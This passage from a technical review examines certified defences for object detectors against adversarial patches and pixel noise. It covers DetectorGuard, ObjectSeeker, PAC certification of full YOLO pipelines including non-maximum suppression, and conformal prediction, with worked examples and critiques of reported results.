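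Whatever the patch shows, the scores it can affect are at least zero and the other scores do not change. The real map therefore contains at least the occupied cells of the worst-case map. If no box from the ordinary detector touches the cluster, the cluster remains unexplained and DetectorGuard raises an alert. If DetectorGuard raises no alert, some box must overlap the object.

The certificate guarantees nothing about the box beyond this overlap. A single box around the whole image would explain every occupied cell, and a neighbouring pedestrian's box might explain the hidden pedestrian's cells if it extends over them. The class can also be wrong, because the map records only that some object is present, so a box labelled "sofa" can explain a dog.

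The certificate does not limit false alerts either. Replacing negative scores with zero puts no upper limit on the scores, so a patch can create a cluster where there is no object. One patch on a wall could then suppress every box in the image. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could hand control back to its driver after an alert, but an attacker may want to force that handover. Against patches that create false boxes, they propose a second classifier that rechecks each box, but they do not prove that this defense works.

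With YOLOv4, clean images also triggered false alerts, at rates of 4.0% on Pascal VOC, 1.6% on COCO and 1.7% on KITTI. At 25 frames a second, a rate of 1.7% would mean about 25 false alerts a minute. Average precision fell only slightly, by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

For a 32 × 32 patch and a confidence threshold at which YOLOv4 finds 80% of the objects in clean VOC images, Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of objects against far patches, 18.6% against close ones and 7.5% against patches over the object. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no errors on clean images raised these figures only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so the map limits them more than the detector does.

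### Covering the patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does not use the robust classifier. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side at a time, which gives 120 masked copies in total, and runs an ordinary detector on each copy. Any line that does not cross the patch produces one copy without it, so the defender does not need to know the patch's size, shape or position.

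In an image 416 pixels wide, the lines are 14 pixels apart. Suppose a car spans pixels 120 to 300 horizontally and a patch covers pixels 200 to 242. The nearest lines outside the patch are at 196 and 252. One copy shows the left 76 pixels of the car, another shows the right 48, and neither includes the patch. The horizontal lines may give two more copies, showing the car above and below the patch. The detector has to recognise the car in at least one of these copies.

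The masked copies produce many partial boxes for the same object, so ObjectSeeker prunes them:

1. Run the detector on the unmasked image as well, to get the base boxes.
2. Delete a masked box if a base box of the same class covers more than 60% of its area.
3. Group the remaining masked boxes that largely overlap, and merge each group into one box.
4. Output the merged boxes together with the base boxes.

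On a clean image, the base boxes usually filter out all the partial boxes. If a patch hides the car from the base detector, the partial boxes remain and form a new box.

The attacker can influence the base boxes and might use one to delete a good masked box. The certificate allows for this. Let B be a masked box from a copy without the patch, G the true box, and τ the deletion limit of 0.6. B guarantees that the output covers more than a fraction T of the object if

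(τ · area of B − area of B outside G) / area of G > T.

A base box that deletes B must cover more than a fraction τ of B's area. In the worst case, the base box covers all of B that lies outside the object, and the numerator is the remaining overlap, which must lie on the object. Merging can only enlarge a box, so it cannot break the guarantee.

Suppose the car is 100 pixels high and the masked box runs from 116 to 196 across, at the correct height. B then has an area of 8,000, of which 400 lies outside the car, and G has an area of 18,000. The result is (4,800 − 400)/18,000 ≈ 0.24, so some output box labelled "car" must cover more than 24% of the car. In their main results, Xiang and colleagues set T to zero, so it is enough for more than 40% of B's area to lie on the object. An object has a certificate if such a box exists for every permitted patch position.

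IoUCert has to bound box offsets because a brightness change affects every cell, but DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker don't have to pass intervals through the box outputs. A patch affects only a few cells of DetectorGuard's map, since each feature depends on a small part of the image, and the proof sets those cells' scores to zero. ObjectSeeker's proof uses copies of the image in which the mask completely covers the patch, so the detector's boxes are the same whatever the patch shows. Instead of computing bounds, ObjectSeeker runs the detector normally, once on each copy, and the detector can have any size, architecture or suppression step.

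### Certified recall

Xiang and colleagues tested both methods with YOLOR, a single-stage detector, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The table shows average precision on clean images and certified recall, both in percent. The confidence thresholds give a clean recall of 80% on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO. DetectorGuard's certificates do not cover an object's class, so the table includes a version of ObjectSeeker that also ignores class.

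| Dataset | Defence | Clean precision | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any class | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, right class | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any class | 69.8 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, right class | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
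| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker, any class | 93.0 | 82.6 | 49.0 | 10.3 |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker, right class | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |

Without a defence, YOLOR's average precision is 94.3% on VOC, 70.3% on COCO and 93.2% on KITTI, so either method lowers it by at most 1.4 points. ObjectSeeker certifies far more objects in every column. The KITTI figure of 82.3% exceeds the clean recall of 80% because the certification criterion is lenient, requiring a detection only to touch the object, while a clean detection needs an IoU of 0.5.

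Patches over the object remain the hardest case. On COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, so it may cover them completely. A patch in the middle of a larger object leaves only part of the object visible in each masked copy. Certified recall for patches over the object falls as the patch grows, but for the other two positions it barely changes on VOC between patches of 1% and 10% of the image. The patch's shape has little effect. On VOC, certified recall for rectangular patches over the object ranges from 16.8% to 21.3%, for shapes from 16 times as wide as high to 16 times as high as wide.

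Defending against two patches requires applying masks in pairs, which roughly squares the number of detector runs. In a small test on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker's certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches close to it and 5.1% for patches over it. Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates rather than complete proofs. *DisPatch* (2025) tested ObjectSeeker outside its one-patch assumption and reports that its performance drops significantly when most images contain several patches.

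### Running cost

DetectorGuard runs each network once. On VOC, YOLOv4 took 54.0 milliseconds per image and the map took 48.5, so the defence roughly doubles the time on one graphics card but adds almost no time when the two run in parallel on separate cards.

ObjectSeeker with 30 lines in each direction needs 121 detector runs, compared with 2,000 for median smoothing. With 10 lines in each direction, it took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card and 117 on eight. Halving the image size to 640 pixels reduced this to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images a second, and certified recall fell from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%. DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the available computation is less than about 20 times what the plain detector needs.

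### What an alert is worth

ObjectSeeker never raises an alert, but this does not by itself make its guarantee stronger. Xiang and colleagues point out that, if a certified box only has to cover part of the object, any defence with alerts can replace an alert with one box per class, each covering the whole image. Every object then lies inside a box of the right class, so certified recall is unchanged. These boxes are no more useful than an alert, since they do not show where the objects are.

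ObjectSeeker's boxes can also become very large under attack. The attacker can place false boxes in the masked copies that still show the patch, and merging may combine them with the correct ones. The certificate does not limit the size of the resulting box or the number of false detections.

Xiang and colleagues offer a variant that guarantees a minimum IoU for far patches. It separates out masked boxes that lie well away from the mask, where the whole object is visible to the detector. Such a box can be removed only if another box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.8. If the masked box fits the object exactly, the output must contain a box whose IoU with the object is at least 0.8. With YOLOR and a required IoU of 0.5, the variant certifies 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. Guaranteeing an IoU is much harder for close patches and patches over the object because the masks cover part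 of the object.

### Later patch defences

Recent certified work on patches has focused on classification. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies which classes appear in an image, but not where. It treats each class as a separate binary classification problem and applies PatchCleanser, a masking defence for classifiers, to each one. Certified average precision is 44.9% on COCO and 56.0% on VOC, compared with 85.3% and 92.6% on clean images.

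These figures are much higher than ObjectSeeker's 15.5% and 18.0% for patches over the object, but they measure an easier task. In a crowd, PatchDEMUX needs only one visible person to establish the class "person", while ObjectSeeker needs a certificate for each person. PatchDEMUX does account for false positives, counting every absent class without a certificate as a possible false detection.

PatchDEMUX can use other classifier defences in place of PatchCleanser, so it could benefit from better ones. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improves certified accuracy on image classification by up to 13.4 points over PatchCleanser. It leaves patches of unknown size to future work, whereas ObjectSeeker's masks already handle them.

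Alerts have also remained useful for classifiers, where a detection certificate guarantees that the defence detects every harmful patched version of an image. Earlier methods could not certify an image that the classifier gets wrong, or one whose masked copies receive different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to both cases.

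In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 patch defences, of which only DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified. Some uncertified defences do well in tests. NutNet, for example, raises the average precision for people under hiding attacks from 30.7% to 76.5%, averaged over 11 detectors. But Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks tailored to existing defences can substantially bypass them, a risk that a certificate removes for the patches it covers.

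Both detector certificates require a clean image with a labelled object. They show what share of objects in a test set is safe, but a camera in operation receives unlabelled images that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the problem of existing patches with certification after deployment.

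## Statistical guarantees for full-size YOLO, including the suppression step

ObjectSeeker's masks cannot remove a change that affects every pixel, and exact verifiers have handled such changes only on small detectors. IoUCert's largest images measure 128 × 128 pixels. YOLO models used in practice typically take 640 × 640 images, which have 25 times as many pixels.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) verifies full-size YOLO models, including NMS. It provides a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which is weaker than a guarantee for every perturbed image. With at least 98% confidence, the detector still finds a given object on at least 98% of randomly perturbed copies of the image. An object counts as found if at least one box that survives NMS has the right class and an IoU with the true box of at least τ, which is 0.5 or 0.7 in the experiments.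 The guarantee applies to the original network, whereas median smoothing certifies a smoothed replacement.

The method has three parts:

1. Run the network on randomly perturbed copies of the image and estimate a range for every raw output.
2. Check whether the object survives NMS for every combination of outputs within these ranges.
3. If some combination loses the object, estimate how far it lies from anything the network really outputs. Remove the region around it and repeat the check.

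### A range for every output

At this resolution, a YOLO model with three anchors per cell has 25,200 candidate boxes on grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. With COCO's 80 classes, each box has 85 numbers, so the method needs about 2.1 million ranges. Bounding them all as separate unknowns would take about a billion samples by a standard sampling formula.

Liu and colleagues reduce the problem to finding a single factor, c. They run the network on 30,000 perturbed copies of an image and record each output's largest deviation from its original value. Each output's range is its original value plus or minus c times its recorded deviation. To choose c, they draw 5,000 fresh copies and look for the smallest value that makes the ranges cover the fresh outputs.

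Suppose the recorded deviations are 0.04 for one box's confidence and 0.05 for another's. On the fresh copies, the first confidence deviates by at most 0.03 and the second by at most 0.06. If no other output needs a larger factor, c is 0.06/0.05 = 1.2. The first range then grows to ±0.048, although ±0.04 would have been enough.

The required number of samples depends only on c, not on the number of outputs. If c were too small for more than 1% of perturbed images, the chance that 5,000 random copies would include none of those images would be below 0.99^5000, or about 10^(−22). This argument doesn't use the first 30,000 copies, which only help give the region a good shape. A poor shape would make the region larger but not invalid.

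Because the ranges come from observed outputs, they do not widen from layer to layer as IBP's do. But they are still intervals, so they include combinations of outputs that never occur together.

### Three rules for suppression

*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) presents NMS as a step-by-step procedure. This procedure is awkward to follow over a range of outputs because each possible ranking leads to different deletions. Liu and colleagues instead describe the result of NMS with three rules. They set the confidence threshold ι to 0.25 and the suppression limit η to 0.45.

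1. Every surviving box has a confidence of at least ι.
2. If a box has a confidence of at least ι but does not survive, some surviving box of the same class has at least the same confidence and overlaps it with an IoU of at least η.
3. Any two surviving boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

If no two confidences are equal, these rules determine the output. The highest-scoring box of a class must survive, because removing it would require a higher-scoring box under rule 2. Rule 3 then excludes every other box of that class that overlaps it strongly. The highest-scoring remaining box must survive for the same reason, and so on down the ranking.

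### How a correct box disappears

A correct box can be lost if its IoU or confidence falls too low, if its predicted class changes, or if a worse-placed box of the same class has higher confidence and suppresses it. Bounds on the correct box alone do not cover the last case.

Suppose a dog's true box spans horizontal pixels 100 to 200. Three candidate boxes match it vertically and have the class "dog". To keep the example simple, only their confidences vary.

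| Box | Edges | IoU with true box | IoU with A | Confidence range | Original image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 to 210 | 0.82 | – | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| B | 145 to 245 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| C | 95 to 195 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

On the original image, A ranks first and removes the other two, so the detector reports one good box. On the perturbed image, C falls below the confidence threshold, and B ranks first and removes A. The detector reports only B, which overlaps the dog too little to count. Yet A's bounds give the right class, a confidence of at least 0.70 and an IoU of 0.82 throughout.

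C's confidence can reach 0.85, so C can also outrank A and remove it. This does no harm, because C fits the dog well and replaces A in the output.

### One safe box is enough

Liu and colleagues call a candidate safe if two conditions hold for every combination of outputs in the region:

- The candidate has the right class, a confidence of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
- No badly placed box can remove it. That is, no other box of the right class has at least the same confidence, a confidence of at least ι, an IoU of at least η with the candidate and an IoU below τ with the true box.

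The safe set contains all such candidates. If it contains at least one, the detector finds the object throughout the region. For any combination of outputs, if the safe box survives NMS, the detector has found the object. If it does not survive, then by rule 2 some surviving box of the same class ranks at least as high and overlaps it strongly. By the second condition, this box cannot be badly placed, so its IoU with the true box is at least τ. The safe box is fixed in advance, as in the stricter quantifier order of the competition's property, but the box in the output may change from image to image.

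The method also computes the highest IoU threshold at which each candidate is safe. This is the smaller of two numbers:

- the candidate's own lowest IoU with the true box, or zero if its class or confidence can fail,
- the lowest IoU with the true box among all boxes that could remove the candidate, or one if there are none.

The object's certified IoU is the highest value among all candidates. In the example, A has a value of 0.38 because B could remove it. B also has 0.38, and C has zero because its confidence can fall below the threshold. The certified IoU is therefore 0.38, and the proof fails. If tighter ranges showed that B's confidence never exceeds 0.69, A's value would rise to 0.82 and the proof would succeed.

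A non-empty safe set is sufficient but not necessary. The check treats B as a threat even if a fourth box always removes B first. The intervals can also cause false alarms, because A and B may never score 0.71 and 0.74 on the same image.

Both boxes in such a pair can move, so Liu and colleagues use Gurobi, a general optimisation program, and represent each maximum and minimum in the IoU formula with a yes-or-no variable. They find the lowest IoU by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. The check takes only 4.9 seconds per object on average because they first rule out most candidates, which can't have the right class or enough confidence.

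This reasoning does not rely on statistics, so if the ranges came from a sound verifier such as IoUCert, the same check would prove that the object survives NMS on every perturbed image.

However, the printed pseudo-code does not match the definition. It compares a candidate only with boxes whose class is uncertain and skips boxes that certainly have the right class. In the example, all three boxes are certainly dogs, so the pseudo-code would never compare A with B and would wrongly certify A at 0.82. If the experiments used the pseudo-code as printed, some of their certificates may not account for this kind of suppression.

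### Removing impossible outputs

When no candidate is safe, the solver returns a combination of outputs that loses the object. The network may be unable to produce this combination, so the method estimates its distance from the nearest real output. If the distance is at most 0.01, the method reports the object as unsafe. Otherwise it treats the combination as a false counterexample, removes a ball around it, and checks NMS again.

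The distance to the nearest sampled output would be a poor estimate. With so many dimensions, random outputs lie far apart, so even a point that the network can produce would seem isolated. The method corrects for this by measuring how isolated real outputs are. For each of 3,000 sampled outputs, it finds the distances n and f to the nearest and farthest of ten others. It then takes k as the largest value of n/(f − n). For the counterexample, it measures n and f against 2,000 new samples and removes a ball of radius

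(n − k(f − n)) / (1 + 2k),

or no ball if this number is negative.

Suppose real outputs lie at distances between 4 and 6 from their neighbours, so k = 4/2 = 2. A counterexample that the network can produce would lie at similar distances from its neighbours, so its ball would have a radius of (4 − 2 · 2)/5 = 0. A counterexample at distances between 20 and 22 would have a ball of radius (20 − 2 · 2)/5 = 3.2. Because this radius is far less than 20, the ball is unlikely to contain real outputs.

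One round of removal raises the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average. Liu and colleagues stop after one round because each round slightly weakens the guarantee and the first provides most of the improvement.

### The sample arithmetic

The method uses 37,000 samples: 30,000 for the shape of the region, 5,000 for the factor c and 2,000 for the distance to the counterexample. Estimating k takes 33,000 outputs, which can come from the first 35,000 of these samples.

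The ranges may fail to cover up to 0.99% of perturbed images, and the removed ball may contain the outputs of another 0.99%. These add up to 1.98%, so at most 2% of random perturbations make the detector lose the object.

The confidence comes from a similar sum. The estimates of c and k each fail with probability at most 0.99%, and the last 2,000 samples give a wrong result with probability at most 2 · 0.995^2000, or about 0.009%. These add up to at most 1.99%, so the confidence is just over 98%.

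This guarantee covers one object in one image. For an image with five certified objects, up to 10% of perturbed copies could lose at least one of them, and the confidence that all five guarantees hold may be as low as 90%. In video at 25 frames a second with fresh noise in each frame, a 2% loss rate would mean losing an object about once every two seconds.

Simple testing can support the same statement with far fewer samples. Suppose the complete detector, including NMS, finds the object in all 194 of 194 randomly perturbed copies of an image. If it lost the object in more than 2% of all perturbed images, the chance of this result would be below 0.98^194, or just under 2%. By the same reasoning, 37,000 successes in a row would limit the loss rate to about one in 9,500.

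Liu and colleagues compare their method with a standard sampling approach that, by their calculation, needs more than 11 million samples. This figure assumes separate bounds for all 25,200 candidates, although the guarantee concerns only the final output. Their range analysis adds a safety margin because it requires the object to survive even for combinations of outputs that no sample produced, but their theorem does not establish a lower loss rate as a result.

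### Results on COCO

The experiments cover medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 COCO images with 527 objects. Each perturbation changes every pixel value by a random amount of up to one or two grey levels (1/255 or 2/255). To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues drew a million further perturbations for each object. Certified robust accuracy is the percentage of certified objects that were also robust in this test.

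The last two columns of the table compare the certified IoU with the IoU found by a 20-step projected gradient descent attack. Each step targets the box that currently fits the object best. The gap is the average absolute difference between the two IoU values. The other columns with results for objects use τ = 0.5.

| Model | Grey levels | Robust in the test, of 527 | Of these, certified | Certified robust accuracy | Mean time | Gap, τ = 0.5 | Gap, τ = 0.7 |
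|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 374 | 95.7% | 99.4% | 109 s | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 365 | 85.8% | 100% | 105 s | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| YOLOv5x | 1 | 387 | 94.8% | 99.7% | 132 s | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| YOLOv5x | 2 | 372 | 90.6% | 99.7% | 128 s | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| YOLOv8x | 1 | 385 | 95.1% | 100% | 132 s | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| YOLOv8x | 2 | 370 | 89.7% | 99.7% | 129 s | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| YOLO11x | 1 | 390 | 94.9% | 98.9% | 147 s | 0.49 | 0.45 |
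| YOLO11x | 2 | 379 | 85.2% | 99.4% | 142 s | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Across all eight models, certified robust accuracy ranges from 98.6% to 100%, and the mean time ranges from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards. For YOLO11x and one grey level, 370 of the 374 certified objects were robust in the test. The other four are consistent with the guarantee, which allows a loss rate of up to 2%.

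Random noise of this size rarely makes an object fail the test. Doubling it for YOLO11x adds only 11 failures, so the 137 objects that fail at one grey level probably include many that the detector misses even without noise.

The method can also rule out false detections. This requires every candidate whose confidence might reach the threshold to overlap a true object sufficiently. NMS doesn't need to be analyzed here because it can only remove boxes. In a small test on ten images with YOLO11x, the method certified 86% to 92% of the robust cases, depending on the type of noise, and issued no false certificates.

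### Certified values above the attack results

In most certification work, a certified IoU is a lower bound for every perturbed image, so no attack can push the IoU below it. The gaps in the table show that the certified IoU here is not such a bound.

With τ = 0.7, a certified IoU is at least 0.7. The IoU after an attack is at most 1, so it can exceed the certified value by at most 0.3. But the average gap between the two is 0.39 to 0.46 across the eight models. If these averages cover only certified objects, the attack must have pushed the IoU below the certified value for at least 13% to 23% of them, depending on the model and the noise level. This minimum assumes that each of those objects has the largest possible gap of 1 and every other object has a gap of 0.3. With more realistic gaps, the share would be much higher.

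The comparison with plain sampling supports the same conclusion. Bounds from a million random copies lie even further from the attack results, with average gaps of 0.47 to 0.62. Liu and colleagues call their bounds tighter because they are closer to the attack results. A worst-case bound approaches the attack result from below as it tightens, but theirs mostly seem to approach it from above. In a separate test with different confidence thresholds and suppression limits, the gaps are only 0.07 to 0.16. The paper does not explain why they are so much smaller.

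### Why 2% can contain every attack

A detector can withstand almost all random perturbations and still fail under attack, because random changes to many pixels largely cancel. Suppose its confidence depends on the sum of all pixel changes, each multiplied by +1 or −1. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 pixel values. If each changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the sum has a standard deviation of

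ε · √(1,228,800/3) = 640ε.

An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can make the sum as large as 1,228,800ε, which is 1,920 standard deviations.

Suppose the detector loses the object when the sum exceeds 10 standard deviations. A random perturbation crosses this threshold with a probability of about 10^(−23), so no realistic number of samples would reveal the problem. An attacker can cross it with only 1/192 of the permitted change at each pixel.

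The 98% guarantee does not reach 10 standard deviations. It would still hold if the detector failed on every perturbation beyond 2.05 standard deviations, because these make up only 2% of random perturbations. Every successful attack lies in that 2%. Reducing the permitted loss rate to one in a million would require about four million successful tests and extend the guarantee only to 4.75 standard deviations.

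Liu and colleagues target realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, rather than the worst case. They argue that robustness with high probability is acceptable in practice, and that demanding complete robustness often makes a network perform much worse. Their theorem holds for any distribution that supplies independent samples, so an engineer could use it with simulated rain or glare. Independent noise in each pixel would model either poorly, because rain and glare change neighbouring pixels together.

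### The dispute over soundness

Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that this approach scales to larger detectors, but write that it "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". This criticism is fair if the certificate is meant to prove that no perturbed image loses the object, and the attack results suggest that such a claim would often be false. But the certificate is valid, with the stated confidence, as a proof that at most 2% of random perturbations lose the object, provided the NMS check follows its definition.

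Brückner and colleagues do not explain the remark about small models, which makes it harder to assess. For small networks, Liu and colleagues also describe a deterministic way to remove impossible outputs, which they apply to a six-layer runway network from Cohen and colleagues. If the initial ranges are sound too, that version should give worst-case guarantees.

The main argument for sampling is that exact verification is hard to scale to full-size detectors. According to Liu and colleagues, existing exact verifiers for detectors handle only two or three convolutional layers and two or three linear ones, though IoUCert has since gone well beyond this. Liu and colleagues also estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a full-size YOLO model.

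They do not show the calculation, but the figure is plausible for linear relaxation against pixelwise changes. A linear formula in all the pixel values has 1,228,800 coefficients, or 4.9 MB at four bytes each. Storing one for each of a million neurons would take 4,900 GB.

The estimate does not rule out every exact method. IBP stores only two numbers per neuron, so its problem at this scale is loose bounds rather than memory. A verifier can also compute linear bounds in batches, which saves memory but takes longer. A brightness change has a single input parameter, so a formula in that parameter has only one coefficient. The memory limit therefore mainly affects pixelwise changes, and IoUCert reports no results for those either.

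### Coverage of future images

Like most certificates for detectors, the PAC guarantee requires a labelled image. Conformal prediction uses labelled images only for calibration and then gives a statistical guarantee for new, unlabelled ones.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply it to complete detectors without retraining them. They adjust the confidence threshold, add a margin around each box and list several possible classes where necessary. To choose the margin, they measure a loss between 0 and 1 on each of n calibration images, such as the share of objects that are not completely inside their boxes. The basic rule takes the smallest margin for which

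(sum of the n losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted average loss. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. With 2,500 calibration images and α = 5%, the losses may add up to 124, an average of just under 5%.

The confidence threshold complicates this rule because it determines which boxes receive a margin. Andéol and colleagues therefore choose the threshold first, then calibrate the margin with a threshold at least as strict as the one they use on new images. They prove that this procedure keeps the average loss within its limit.

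*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to enlarge the boxes that YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 predict on LARD images. The enlarged boxes were meant to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time, and did so 73.9% to 77.1% of the time. They were 11% to 16% larger than the originals, measured by the square root of their area. The coverage probably exceeds the target because the method calibrates the four edges separately and allows each an error rate of only 7.5%.

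The guarantee holds on average over future images that resemble the calibration set, not for every perturbed copy of one image. A 70% target allows the box to miss part of the runway on 30% of images, and these could include every foggy approach. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions. Attacked images do not resemble the calibration set, so the guarantee does not cover them. But the enlarged box is available during a landing, when the true box is unknown.
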